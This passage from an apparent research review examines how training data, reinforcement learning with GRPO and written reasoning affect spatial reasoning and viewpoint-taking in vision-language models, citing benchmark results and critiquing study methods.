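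### Where the gains level off

InternVL3-8B improved most with the first 3 million examples, gaining 22 of its eventual 27 points on VSI-Bench and 40 of its eventual 44 on MindCube. Its ViewSpatial score peaked at 56.7 with 2 million examples, then fell to 54.6 with more. People score 79.2 on VSI-Bench, and Cai and colleagues conclude that more data alone is unlikely to produce human-level spatial understanding.

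Gains slowed similarly with Liu and colleagues' dataset. The first fifth of the data gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B most of its gain, and the team infers that further progress would take exponentially more data. In *SIMS-V*, Brown, Ray and colleagues (2025) saw gains slow at a much smaller scale when they trained LLaVA-Video-7B on questions about videos of simulated homes.

| Study and test | Before training | Part of the data | All of the data |
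|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, VSI-Bench | 42.1 | 64.4 (3 million) | 68.7 (8 million) |
| Cai and colleagues, MMSI-Bench | 28.0 | 41.9 (3 million) | 43.3 (8 million) |
| Liu and colleagues, average of eight tests | 50.0 | 57.6 (20%) | 59.7 (100%) |
| Brown and colleagues, VSI-Bench | 36.0 | 42.5 (5,000) | 44.4 (25,000) |

The gains slowed after about 5,000 examples in one study, 0.8 million in another and 3 million in the third. There is evidently no fixed number of examples at which this happens. Gains slow when a particular model has little left to learn from a particular mix of data.

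In *Visual Spatial Tuning*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of tripling the training data. Their full dataset has 4.1 million examples covering 19 tasks, and they mixed in general data to preserve other abilities. Tripling both kinds of data raised the average spatial score by 1.1 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, 1.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.7 for a 32-billion-parameter model. Scores rose by about 4 points on BLINK and by 2 to 4 on VSI-Bench, but on MMSI-Bench, which has hand-written questions, they stayed flat or fell slightly at all three sizes.

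*Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split for a newer Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. Most of the transfer to outside tests had appeared after 10,000 examples, while the score on the matching test kept rising up to 50,000. A rising score on a matching test can therefore hide that transfer to other tests has nearly stopped improving.

### Which questions help

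Cai and colleagues also trained InternVL3-8B on ten datasets one at a time. Training on VSI-590K alone raised its VSI-Bench score to 64.0, so a dataset one-fourteenth the size of the full mix gave about 80% of the full mix's gain. But the same training lowered the MindCube score from 41.5 to 26.7, which is below chance, and the SITE score from 41.1 to 34.7. Rel3D, a dataset about relations between pairs of objects, raised the ViewSpatial score to 57.7, higher than the full mix did. Six of the ten datasets lowered the model's average score over five tests.

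Training on more than a million examples of one kind of question showed which skills support others. The figures are changes relative to the model's earlier scores:

| Training questions | Measurement | Spatial relations | Perspective-taking | Which side of an object is visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | +52.5% | +18.4% | +6.4% | −7.6% |
| Spatial relations | +10.6% | +18.7% | −19.2% | −61.5% |
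| Perspective-taking | +3.0% | −0.2% | +83.8% | +46.1% |

Training on measurement questions improved performance on spatial relations about as much as training on relation questions did, perhaps because a model that can estimate distances can also compare them. Training on perspective-taking questions helped the model identify the visible side of an object but did not improve spatial relations, and training on relations made perspective-taking worse. If the training built a single spatial ability, scores in all four columns should have improved together.

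The team also found some transfer between tasks that look different. Training a model to match first-person and outside views of the same activity made it better at finding paths through mazes. Training it to match objects between two photographs of a cluttered table helped it work out how cameras were positioned relative to each other. The team selected these examples because they were interesting, so these examples show that such transfer is possible but not how common it is.

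Brown and colleagues compared two mixes of training questions to see whether training should copy the test. One mix matched the question types and proportions of VSI-Bench, except for route planning, which was too complex to generate. The other had only three types: the distance between objects, the direction of one object from another, and the order in which objects appear. The three-type mix did better at every size from 1,000 to 25,000 examples.

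This doesn't show that fewer question types are better in general. When the team trained the model on each type separately, the counting questions lowered its counting score by 22 points with open-ended answers and 5 with multiple choice. They suggest this happened because the simulated homes contain a wider range of objects than the real homes in the test. So the mix that copied the benchmark included questions that did harm, and the smaller mix left them out.

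Yang and colleagues added one kind of data at a time to Qwen2.5-VL-3B and found that each mostly helped with its own kind of input:

| Data added | CV-Bench, 3D | BLINK | MMSI-Bench | VSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | 72.6 | 49.2 | 26.1 | 29.6 |
| Single images | 93.4 | 50.6 | 28.8 | 38.7 |
| Several images | 92.4 | 55.4 | 32.7 | 38.4 |
| General videos | 92.3 | 57.6 | 31.9 | 38.1 |
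| Spatial videos | 93.1 | 55.6 | 31.3 | 54.7 |

Training on single images helped somewhat with video, raising the VSI-Bench score by 9 points. Adding spatial videos raised it by almost 17 more, although they make up only 2.1% of the full dataset. General videos had no such effect, so the gain from spatial videos must come from their spatial questions and the similarity of those questions to the test.

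Among the single-image data, captions describing a scene's layout seemed especially useful. A language model wrote them from the true 3D positions of the objects, and adding them raised the CV-Bench score from 72.3 to 83.8. Some of that gain made up for a 6-point drop caused by the data added just before. The result still supports the idea that a lack of spatial descriptions in training data holds back models that generate text.

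Zhi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Spatial Reasoning in MLLMs through Programmatic Data Synthesis*, compared training on images, videos and a mixture of both, using 30,000 to 300,000 examples. Images alone worked well at first but levelled off, videos alone improved results steadily, and the mixture did best. They also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B separately on 300,000 examples from each of three datasets. Its average on seven tests rose from 48.0 to 54.7 with their own data and to 52.3 with SPAR, but fell to 45.4 with SAT, a set of template questions from a simulator.

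### Tests unlike the training questions

In SIMS-V, LLaVA-Video-7B improved by an average of 17 points on the three question types it was trained on and 3 points on the other five types in VSI-Bench. Among those five, room size scores rose by 14 points, probably because judging room size depends on the same sense of scale as judging distance, while object size scores fell by 6. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which had the same training, gained 15 points on the trained types, with no average change on the other five.

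The two models also differed on OpenEQA, a benchmark of questions about places as a robot would see them. LLaVA-Video-7B gained 8.6 points and LLaVA-OneVision-7B gained 0.1. The same dataset may build a general ability in one model but improve another only on the kinds of questions it contains, even when both models have the same language model and image encoder.

Elmaaroufi and colleagues tested whether training transfers between collections of driving scenes. They trained Llama 3.2 11B on questions about one collection, BDD100K, and its accuracy on new BDD100K questions rose from 31% to 80.7%. Its accuracy on NuImages, which covers different cities, rose from 38% to 67.1%. In another run, they trained on only six question types, such as left, right and counting. Accuracy across all types rose by 47.5 points on BDD100K and 37.9 on NuImages, and most of the types left out of training improved.

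Much of this gain probably has little to do with spatial understanding. By the stated settings, the second run used only about 1,600 examples. Some of the largest gains, of 80 to 94 points, were on yes-or-no questions about whether the leftmost or rightmost object is wider than it is tall. The model must have started at 20% or less on these, which again suggests it often failed to give usable answers. Training fixed that, but we can't tell from the scores how much else the model learned.

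*3D Primitives are a Spatial Language for VLMs* (2026) offers cleaner evidence that spatial training transfers to different kinds of pictures. It reports fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B only on pictures of simple shapes, then testing it on photographs. Scores rose by 9.7% on the two-dimensional part of CV-Bench, 3.3% on the three-dimensional part and 2.1% on BLINK. The model can't have memorised typical furniture arrangements from pictures of simple shapes, but the gains on depth and on BLINK were small.

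*SpatiaLab* (2026) reports gains of 5 to 12 points on three outside tests after fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model on questions in 30 subcategories, and attributes the gains to the variety of the questions. A result from Spatial-DISE, a dataset that Mallahnezhad and colleagues discuss, fits this explanation. Training on one type of spatial task raised scores only on outside tests of the same type and sometimes lowered them on others, while training on the whole dataset raised scores on all the outside tests. The whole dataset is also larger than any of its parts, so its size may explain some of the improvement.

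Controlling a robot is even less like answering practice questions. Cai and colleagues had InternVL3-8B direct a simulated robot arm without any training for the task. Training on their spatial data raised its success rate from 10.4% to 16.6% with the standard instructions and from 20.8% to 33.3% with clearer object names. These percentages are consistent with a test of 48 tasks, which would make the gains three and six extra successes. The results are encouraging, but so few extra successes don't establish a general ability.

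### Effects on other abilities

Spatial training can weaken abilities that the training questions neglect. After the full SenseNova training, InternVL3-8B improved from 81.7 to 84.9 on MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, and from 57.1 to 71.2 on V*, which tests the perception of small details. But it fell from 92.1 to 84.9 on DocVQA, which tests document reading, and from 55.6 to 49.4 on MMMU, which asks questions from many academic subjects. Cai and colleagues call the declines marginal, but that description fits Qwen3-VL-8B better, since it lost 0.4 points on DocVQA and 3.3 on MMMU.

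*Visual Spatial Tuning* claims no side effects on general abilities, and its averages mostly support this. But the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 58.6 to 50.6 on MMMU after supervised training. Liu and colleagues' version of the same model fell from 55.2 to 49.4 on their own run of the test. Both teams mixed in general data from LLaVA-OneVision, whose own 7-billion-parameter model scores only 48.8 on MMMU. That data, rather than the spatial questions, may have lowered the stronger model's scores towards that level.

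Brown and colleagues added no general data, yet LLaVA-Video-7B's score on VideoMME, a broad video test, fell only from 63.3 to 63.1. Training on only 25,000 examples left less opportunity to overwrite what the model knew. They still attribute some small losses on other tests to forgetting and recommend mixing in general data.

A lower score can also reflect a change in how the model answers. *SpatialChain* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-4B on the paper's worked answers raised accuracy on the paper's own test from 78.4% to 82.2%, but lowered it from 45.3% to 38.0% on ERQA, a test of reasoning for robots, and from 79.1% to 75.7% on EmbSpatial-Bench. After training, every answer began with the same words, and the written reasoning on ERQA shrank to 15% of its former length. The paper attributes the losses to this learned style, partly because the model could still judge relations in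 the image plane. Style could also explain some of the losses on EmbSpatial-Bench in the SenseNova experiment, although nobody has tested this.

### More variety or another objective?

Researchers who favour more data can explain the plateau as a lack of variety. Their best evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who re-tested the SenseNova version of Qwen3-VL-8B on eight spatial tests. The model averaged 55.5, slightly below the original's 56.7. It improved on VSI-Bench and MMSI-Bench but fell from 66.1 to 56.4 on BLINK. Liu and colleagues then trained the original model on their own 3 million examples and 800,000 from SenseNova, and it averaged 62.1.

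Less than half as much spatial data therefore gave a better result, which suggests that the composition of the SenseNova mix limited the model more than the amount of data did. Liu and colleagues also added an equal amount of general data, which may have prevented some of the losses. Their model's average score tended to rise as they added task types, with occasional dips. They attribute its remaining weakness on tabletop and outdoor scenes to poor coverage of such scenes in the training data.

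A small, carefully made dataset can also compete with others of its size. In *MultihopSpatial* (2026), training on about 6,800 human-written examples gave better results on outside tests than training on a similar number from another dataset, though this result came from reward-based training.

More variety also brings diminishing returns. When Zhi and colleagues increased the number of scenes to 8,000, each addition helped less than the one before. They also kept the number of scenes at 6,000 and compared template questions with more varied ones written by a language model. Scores with the template questions fell beyond 120,000 examples, probably because the model overfitted to their wording. Scores with the varied questions stayed high but roughly level, so further examples added little.

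Critics argue that training on questions and answers mainly teaches a model to use what it already perceives. According to *Sophon*, open models that score 85 to 94% on tests such as What'sUp and BLINK show no spatial competence on a test without familiar objects and settings, although untrained people solve it accurately. Its analysis of fine-tuned models finds that training redirects existing perceptual information to the answer but does not improve perception. If so, the gains from this training should stop once the model uses all the information its image encoder supplies.

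That limit does not necessarily apply when the encoder keeps training, as it did in *Visual Spatial Tuning* and Liu and colleagues' experiments. The limit also does not imply that a new objective would do better. In DK-VLM, the estimated 3D positions helped much more than the added training objective, so the evidence so far is stronger for better geometric information than for a new objective.

Cai and colleagues argue that relying on new algorithms was premature before anyone had tried spatial data at scale, but they expect further progress to need more than data. Scores also plateau at a higher level in larger models. With the full *Visual Spatial Tuning* data, models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters had average spatial scores of 61.7, 63.4 and 65.3, a bigger difference than tripling the data made. On MMSI-Bench, however, the 32-billion-parameter model scored only 36.0 and the best SenseNova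 model 43.3, compared with 97.2 for people.

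## Do reinforcement learning and written reasoning add anything?

Most of the training in the previous section was supervised, in which the model learned to reproduce reference answers. Developers can also reward a model for correct answers and have it write out its reasoning before it answers. They usually combine the two, but can use either alone. In the studies that found a benefit, rewards raised scores by up to about four points over supervised training. Written reasoning added less than a point in two experiments that isolated its effect, and lowered scores sharply in a third.

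### Two objectives on one question

Suppose the question is "How far is the sofa from the lamp, in metres?" and the true distance is 2.5. Supervised training minimises

*L* = −Σᵢ log *P*(*o*ᵢ | *o*₁, …, *o*ᵢ₋₁, *q*, *v*)

where *o*ᵢ is the *i*-th piece of the reference answer, *q* is the question and *v* is the image. If the answer is just a number, *L* depends only on the probability the model gives to "2.5". If that probability is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3, whether the model puts the remaining 0.9 on "2.4" or on "40". A near miss costs as much as a wild guess.

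The studies below use a reinforcement learning method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). It turns the reward *r* for each answer into an advantage by comparing it with the whole group of answers sampled for the same question:

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

For distances, the reward can give partial credit. VSI-Bench's scoring rule, for example, has ten tolerances, from 5% to 50%, and the score is the share of them that the answer meets. With this rule as the reward, four sampled estimates might give:

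| Estimate | Error | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 m | 4% | 1.0 | +1.39 |
| 1.9 m | 24% | 0.6 | +0.28 |
| 3.3 m | 32% | 0.4 | −0.28 |
| 4.0 m | 60% | 0.0 | −1.39 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.36. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely. If *ρ* is an answer's new probability divided by its old one, GRPO maximises the group's average of

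min[ *ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A* ]

minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. The clipping removes the incentive to change an answer's probability by more than a small fraction *ε* in one update.

If all four answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group. GRPO therefore can't teach an answer that the model never samples. When the answers include written reasoning, every word of a response gets the same advantage, so a correct final answer also reinforces any mistakes in the reasoning before it.

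### How much the rewards add

In *Spatial Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained SpatialLadder, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on only 26,610 examples. The model first learned to draw boxes around the objects in a question, then to answer spatial questions directly. Next, it imitated 1,255 worked answers from a larger model to learn the format for written reasoning. In the last stage, it wrote out its reasoning and was trained with GRPO, using rewards for correct answers.

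Li and colleagues started with boxes because of a test on 200 questions about direction. The original model scored 36.5% without hints, 41.5% when the picture had boxes around the objects, and 46.0% when it also had arrows. They conclude that the model could reason but perceived poorly. However, it still got more than half the questions wrong with both hints, so finding the objects can't have been its main problem. After all three stages, it scored 82.0% without hints.

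In *Visual Spatial Tuning*, Yang and colleagues added two stages to the supervised training, with 135,000 more examples. The model first imitated written reasoning and then trained with GRPO. *MultihopSpatial* gives a cleaner comparison of supervision and GRPO because it trained the same model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on the same 6,791 examples with each method. Its questions combine up to three conditions, such as the farthest rectangular object in front of a seated person. The model gives a multiple-choice answer and a box around the object, without written reasoning.

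| Study and model size | Test | Supervised | Reward-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 3 billion | VSI-Bench | 43.9 | 45.7 |
| Yang and colleagues, 3 billion | Average of five spatial tests | 57.1 | 57.4 |
| Yang and colleagues, 7 billion | Average of five spatial tests | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| *MultihopSpatial*, 4 billion | Its own test | 58.1 | 61.8 |

In the first three rows, the reward-based model also had the supervised training and some practice at written reasoning. SpatialLadder's base model scored 29.4 on VSI-Bench, so supervised training accounts for about nine-tenths of its gain. Across the team's three main tests, leaving out the reward stage lowered scores by 2.1 points, compared with 9.4 for leaving out the supervised spatial questions.

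The reward stage mainly made SpatialLadder more consistent. Li and colleagues sampled eight answers per question and measured the entropy of their rewards, which is zero when all eight earn the same reward. Entropy fell from 1.47 to 0.66 during the reward stage, while accuracy rose by only about two points. This is what one would expect if GRPO mostly makes a model settle on answers it already gave some of the time.

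The lead of nearly four points in *MultihopSpatial* is larger than sampling error on 4,500 questions, but results may also vary between GRPO runs. In a version that rewarded both answers and boxes, the model scored 61.1% when the two rewards had equal weight. The score fell to 59.9% when both weights were doubled, a change that should have almost no effect because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. Doubling only the weight on the answer lowered answer accuracy to 52.5%, although one would expect it to rise. The comparison with supervised training needs repeating before anyone relies on the exact gap.

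### Does the writing help?

SpatialLadder scored 0.8 points higher with written reasoning than without it. Yang and colleagues tested the same model both ways on the 1,000 questions of MMSI-Bench:

| Stage | Answering directly | Writing reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating written reasoning | 33.6 | 31.7 |
| After GRPO | 34.7 | 35.3 |

After imitation alone, the model did slightly worse when it reasoned in writing than when it answered directly. GRPO reversed that, but the final advantage of writing is only six questions, well within sampling error. Training on written reasoning also raised the model's score on direct answers by about seven points, from 26.4. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model picked up spatial knowledge from the worked answers. The examples also contained new questions about multiple views, which could have helped without the reasoning.

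General-purpose models show a somewhat larger benefit. In *MultihopSpatial*, versions of Qwen3-VL that reason first scored 3.7 to 5.9 points higher than versions that answer at once, across four model sizes. Reasoning changed InternVL-3.5's scores by −1.5 to +2.3 points and slightly lowered GLM-4.6V's. GPT-5.2 rose from 19.3% to 57.9% with reasoning, but its first score is below the 25% expected from guessing, so without reasoning it probably often failed to give a usable answer.

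Models that answered more questions correctly did not always locate the object more accurately. In the two smallest Qwen models, reasoning lowered the share of questions with both a correct answer and an accurate bounding box. Models can also fail to follow their own reasoning. In one example, three leading models wrote that the object had to be in front of a person, then chose one that wasn't.

### The evidence against

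Cai and colleagues found a much worse effect when they trained InternVL3-8B for the relative-direction task in VSI-Bench, in which the model must work out where one object lies from a position beside another. They trained each version on roughly 100,000 examples, with one of three kinds of written reasoning or none. GPT-5 wrote the first kind from the question and correct answer. The second placed objects and cameras on a coarse grid seen from above. The third built a similar map step by step with exact coordinates, estimating how the camera moved between frames.

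| Training | Average answer length (tokens) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 42.1 |
| Direct answers | 3.4 | 40.6 |
| Explanations by GPT-5 | 1,175.5 | 26.5 |
| Coarse map | 3,940.7 | 17.0 |
| Exact map | 2,534.5 | 31.8 |
| Fuller set, direct answers and exact maps | 190.8 | 49.2 |
| The same, then GRPO | 1,299.2 | 43.1 |

Cai and colleagues write that careful reasoning formats bring modest benefits, but all three formats did worse than direct answers in these results. They suspect that long spatial reasoning accumulates contradictions and mistakes. This is plausible for a map built frame by frame, because an early error in the camera's position shifts everything the model adds later. If an answer needed ten steps and the model got each one right 90% of the time, all ten would be right only about 35% of the time.

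It is unclear whether the scores cover only relative direction or all of VSI-Bench. The text describes a test of relative direction, but the 42.1 given for the untrained model is its average over the whole benchmark, and it scored 39.3 on relative direction alone. If the other scores are also overall averages, some of the drop may come from questions about sizes and distances, which the versions trained only on direction were not trained to answer.

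On either reading, the three reasoning formats scored below the baseline of always giving the most common answer, which is 34.0 for the whole benchmark and 47.9 for relative direction. Poor spatial reasoning alone would hardly lower the scores that much. Some answers may have been unusable, especially with the coarse map, where the model wrote nearly 4,000 tokens per question.

The drop after GRPO may also have occurred mainly because the rewards led the model to write out a map, its weaker method, more often. Before GRPO, its answers averaged 191 tokens, which suggests that it usually answered directly. If every answer was either a few tokens long or a full map of about 2,500 tokens, roughly 7% of answers contained a map before GRPO and half did afterwards.

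### Why the studies disagree

The strength of the starting model explains part of the disagreement. GRPO works by reinforcing good answers, so the model must already produce some. Yang and colleagues gained 2.1 points with their 7-billion-parameter model but only 0.2 with the smaller one. Size alone can't explain the disagreement, since the 3-billion-parameter SpatialLadder improved while Cai and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model got worse.

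The amount of supervised data doesn't clearly predict how much reinforcement learning helps either. It added about two points after SpatialLadder's small dataset and about the same to the larger model in *Visual Spatial Tuning*, which had far more supervised training. In *MultihopSpatial*, GRPO did well without an earlier supervised spatial stage. These three results come from different base models and tests, so they could hide a moderate effect of data. A closer comparison, between SpatialLadder and the smaller model in *Visual Spatial Tuning*, hints at such an effect. Both started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but the reward stage raised SpatialLadder's VSI-Bench score by 1.8 points and lowered the other model's by 0.2.

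The form of the reasoning is a more likely cause. Yang and colleagues compared formats before applying GRPO. Reasoning with three-dimensional boxes and calculations scored 29.2 on MMSI-Bench, and describing the layout in words scored 30.0. When the model that wrote the training examples was also given a correct top-down plan of the scene, the score rose to 31.1. These differences are small, but they agree with the results of Cai and colleagues, whose exact map did far better than the coarse one. Accurate examples are not enough, though, because the model still has to estimate the layout itself when it answers a new question.

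*MultihopSpatial* succeeded without written reasoning, which also suggests that much of the benefit comes from the rewards. Nobody has yet run all four combinations of rewards and written reasoning on the same model and data, which would show how much each contributes.

### What the reward checks

A badly chosen reward can undo earlier training. Yang and colleagues used GRPO to improve a model's three-dimensional boxes around objects. They first rewarded overlap with the true boxes and recall, the share of real objects that the model found. Recall does not penalise boxes drawn where there are no objects, so the model learned to draw too many. This lowered its average precision, which does penalise such boxes, from 20.2 to 13.8. Replacing recall with the F1 score, which also penalises them, raised average precision to 24.4.

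Distance rewards can be too lenient. The formula that Li and colleagues print for SpatialLadder gives the full reward to any estimate within 50% of the true value. It looks like a misprint of VSI-Bench's rule, which compares the relative error with one minus each threshold instead of the threshold itself. Under the printed formula, the estimates of 2.4, 1.9 and 3.3 metres in the example would all earn a reward of 1, so GRPO would not favour the closest.

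Rewarding a box as well as an answer should make lucky guesses less profitable. In *MultihopSpatial*, the box reward rises with the overlap between the model's box and the true one, and even boxes that miss earn more when they are closer. Adding it changed little:

| Training | Correct answer | Correct answer and accurate box |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 58.1% | 49.0% |
| GRPO, answer reward | 61.8% | 51.6% |
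| GRPO, answer and box rewards | 61.1% | 52.3% |

The answer reward alone brought most of the improvement in boxes, and the remaining 0.7 points are within the variation between runs.

The effect on other tests was also small. After longer training with both rewards, the model's answer accuracy on *MultihopSpatial* rose from 37.8% to 62.9%, but its average on five outside tests rose only from 56.7 to 58.0. A 32-billion-parameter model gained 2.6 points on the outside tests, although its VSI-Bench score fell from 66.9 to 64.5. The researchers compared rewards with supervised training only on their own test, so these gains don't show that spatial skills transfer better when taught with rewards than with supervised training.

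## Can training data teach a model to change viewpoint?

Training data can teach a model to answer from another person's position, sometimes with only a few thousand examples. The gains are uneven and often come with worse performance on questions about the camera's view. Ordinary image-text data does little to teach this skill because people photograph things from a few usual angles and rarely specify whose left they mean when they write "left".

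### One cup, two correct answers

On a floor plan with distances in metres, a viewer at (0, 0) faces a person at (0, 4), who looks back. A cup stands at (1, 4), one metre to the person's side. If the unit vector **f** = (*a*, *b*) is the direction someone faces, their right-hand direction is **r** = (*b*, −*a*).

The displacement from the person to the cup is **d** = (1, 0). The cup is to the right if **d**·**r** is positive and to the left if it is negative. From the person's viewpoint, the cup is in front if **d**·**f** is positive and behind if it is negative.

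| Whose directions | **f** | **r** | **d**·**r** | **d**·**f** | The cup is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The viewer's | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | to the right |
| The person's, facing the viewer | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | to the left |
| The person's, after turning 90° to their left | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 0 | 1 | in front |
| The person's, after turning 90° to their right | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 | behind |

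The cup never moves, and the viewer's answer stays the same. To give the person's answer, a model has to work out which way the person faces and then apply the rule. A model that has only learned to swap left and right for people facing the camera will fail when the person turns sideways.

A caption that says "a cup to the left of a woman" is hard to learn from unless it gives the frame of reference. Mallahnezhad and colleagues cite a case from the RoboSpatial dataset in which a bowl is in front of a car in one frame of reference and behind it in another. Training on both labels without naming the frames would give a model contradictory answers for the same picture.

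### Photographs from the usual angles

People photograph aeroplanes from below but rarely photograph cars that way. *Paparazzi* (Voigt, Hombeck et al., 2023) used CLIP to search the web collection LAION-5B for both views. The top three results for "airplane from the bottom" were mostly right, but none of the top three for cars showed the underside. Searching with image embeddings of car undersides instead of words turned up dozens of examples. LAION-5B therefore does contain such photographs, though they are rare, and CLIP failed to match the words to them.

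A more systematic test used a virtual camera placed at 1,002 points around 3D models of cars, aeroplanes, motorbikes, mugs and benches. It compared CLIP's scores for six named views, such as front and top, with an ideal pattern that peaks at the right viewpoint, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. CLIP's divergence was between 4.05 and 4.21 for every object and view. By the paper's definition of the ideal pattern, a model that gave all 1,002 views the same score would have a divergence of about 4.12. CLIP may still have ranked some views correctly, because very small differences in similarity would hardly change the divergence.

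The team then fine-tuned CLIP on 6,000 rendered images per category. Ordinary contrastive fine-tuning lowered the divergence only to between 3.85 and 4.04. Adding random views and hard negatives to the loss lowered the divergence to between 1.88 and 3.73 on new objects from the same categories. Captioned views were therefore not enough without an objective that rewarded telling them apart.

The training objective can also reward a model for ignoring viewpoint. In *Omniview-Tuning*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected 4.6 million captioned images of roughly 100,000 objects from many angles. They trained CLIP to give different views of the same object similar embeddings, which improved its recognition of objects from unusual viewpoints by about 9 to 10 points. The prompt for writing the captions gave the object's category but not the viewpoint. This training teaches a model to recognise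 a chair from any side, but doesn't reward it for recording which side the picture shows. The virtual camera photographed the 3D models only from the upper hemisphere, so the collection lacks views of them from below.

### Whose left do models use?

A frame of reference is harder to choose for an object without a front, such as a ball, because speakers have to assign the object a front. English speakers say that a cup between them and a ball is in front of the ball. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that Hausa speakers tend to apply their own forward direction to the ball, so the same cup is behind it. Tamil speakers tend to turn the directions by 180 degrees, as if the ball were facing them, which swaps left and right as well as front and back.

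Lee and colleagues built a test called COMFORT from rendered scenes in which one object circles another in steps of 10 degrees. When the question did not specify a viewpoint, six of the nine models used the camera's, as English speakers usually do, and the other three showed no clear preference. When the question asked for another viewpoint, the models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 78.3% from the camera's viewpoint, but only about 51% on average from the other two.

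The team also tested GPT-4o in 109 languages. Its answers in Tamil and Hausa fitted the English convention best. In Tamil, the error was 40.4 under the English convention and 55.2 under the one Tamil speakers prefer. The researchers worry that English conventions dominate multilingual models. This is plausible if most spatial text in training is English, but the questions were machine-translated and may not sound natural to native speakers.

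*SPINBENCH* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Some questions showed a face before and after a turn, and the model had to identify which way the person had turned, from either the viewer's perspective or the person's own. The scores are Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing, 1 for perfect accuracy and negative for accuracy below chance.

| | Viewer's perspective | Person's own perspective |
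|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.94 | −0.66 |
| GPT-5 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| People | 0.25 | 0.61 |

With two choices, a kappa of −0.66 means that about 17% of answers were right. Gemini 2.5 Pro evidently detected the turn in most cases but gave its direction from the wrong perspective. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training data contains too many descriptions from the viewer's perspective. Human participants did better from the person's own perspective, however, which complicates this explanation. If captions describe turns as people naturally do, they should have pushed models toward that perspective.

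Another part of the test covered how the relation between two objects would look from a different position. GPT-5 scored 0.94 from the opposite side, where the model only has to reverse the relation, but 0.38 from the left, where it has to turn a front-back relation into a left-right one. People scored 0.96 and 0.89. Perception wasn't GPT-5's only problem, because even when the question gave the original relation in words, it scored only 0.53 from the left, compared with 1.00 from the opposite side.

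Models released in mid-2026 still answered more accurately from the camera's view than from other viewpoints. In *LeRF* (Xiao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6-Terra answered 81% of questions correctly from the camera's view, 56% from the viewpoint of a person or object in the scene, and 53% from an imagined observer's. Claude Sonnet 5 at its higher reasoning setting scored 84%, 48% and 46%.

Models also copy people's habit of leaving out the frame of reference. In *AlloEgo-VLM*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked five older models questions such as "Where is the plant?" Between 95 and 100% of the answers omitted the frame, so a robot or a person reading them could easily look on the wrong side.

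### Teaching a model which way things face

The most direct remedy is to label which way people and objects face. *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models* (Leonard and Murray, 2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-13B on scenes with a figure at different angles. The model was right every time the figure's left and right matched the camera's, and wrong every time they were reversed.

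They fine-tuned the model to use special tokens to write out the positions of a person's shoulders and hips, then the direction the body faces. Accuracy on the reversed cases rose from 0 to 95%. On COCO photographs that the model had not trained on, it rose from 14 to 86%, but accuracy on photographs where the two viewpoints agree fell from 83 to 58%. The samples are small, apparently 36 and 12 photographs respectively, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

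Leonard and Murray argue that the special tokens are necessary to overcome the bias fully. A version given the same information as ordinary text scored lower on the artificial scenes (85% on the reversed cases) but slightly higher on the COCO photographs (89%). The orientation labels therefore seem to matter more than their format. The original model already had internal units that responded to the figure's direction, so fine-tuning probably strengthened existing information.

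Xiao and colleagues used orientation labels to prepare models for reinforcement learning. They first taught versions of Qwen3.5 to locate the relevant person or object and draw arrows for its front, left and up directions. They then trained the models with GRPO on about 8,000 questions, most of them about other viewpoints, and rewarded only the final answer. The table shows the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on perspective-taking questions from OmniSpatial, a separate benchmark.

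| Training | Camera's view | Person's or object's view | Imagined observer's view | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 80.2 | 47.1 | 44.6 | 52.8 |
| Orientation labels | 69.8 | 34.5 | 34.2 | 40.9 |
| GRPO, no arrows | 80.3 | 49.4 | 45.2 | 54.3 |
| Labels, then GRPO, no arrows | 72.9 | 54.6 | 49.4 | 57.2 |
| Labels, then GRPO, with arrows | 74.3 | 54.0 | 55.7 | 58.0 |

Training on orientation labels alone made the model worse at answering questions, but it made the later training more effective. Most of the benefit remained without arrows, so the model had learned more than how to read them. When the researchers rotated the arrows by 90 degrees, overall accuracy fell by only four points.

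The gain in the imagined-observer column is less certain because the scores are consistent with a set of only 83 questions. On ViewSpatial, scores on questions about where things are relative to a person improved similarly, from 65.5% to 74.2%.

The drop on questions asked from the camera's view doesn't seem to come from the model changing viewpoint too readily, because the finished model drew arrows for only 3% of those questions. The drop had already appeared after training on the labels, and GRPO recovered less than half of it.

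Chen and colleagues instead trained models on answers that give both viewpoints. They fine-tuned a model on 500 hand-corrected examples, used it to write more, and had people check the new ones, for a total of about 4,000. Then, in a simulator, a robot had to find objects from instructions such as "find the plant right of the sofa", and the researchers counted the sofa's own right as correct.

The average success rate rose from 57% to 78%. With a sofa facing the robot, success rose from none of ten trials to all ten. With a wheelchair facing away from the robot, it fell from all ten trials to five, even though the viewer's and the object's frames agree in that case. The model probably misjudged which way the wheelchair faced. The average also depends on the researchers' choice of frame, since an English speaker who says "right" may well mean the viewer's right rather than the object's.

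### Chains of turns

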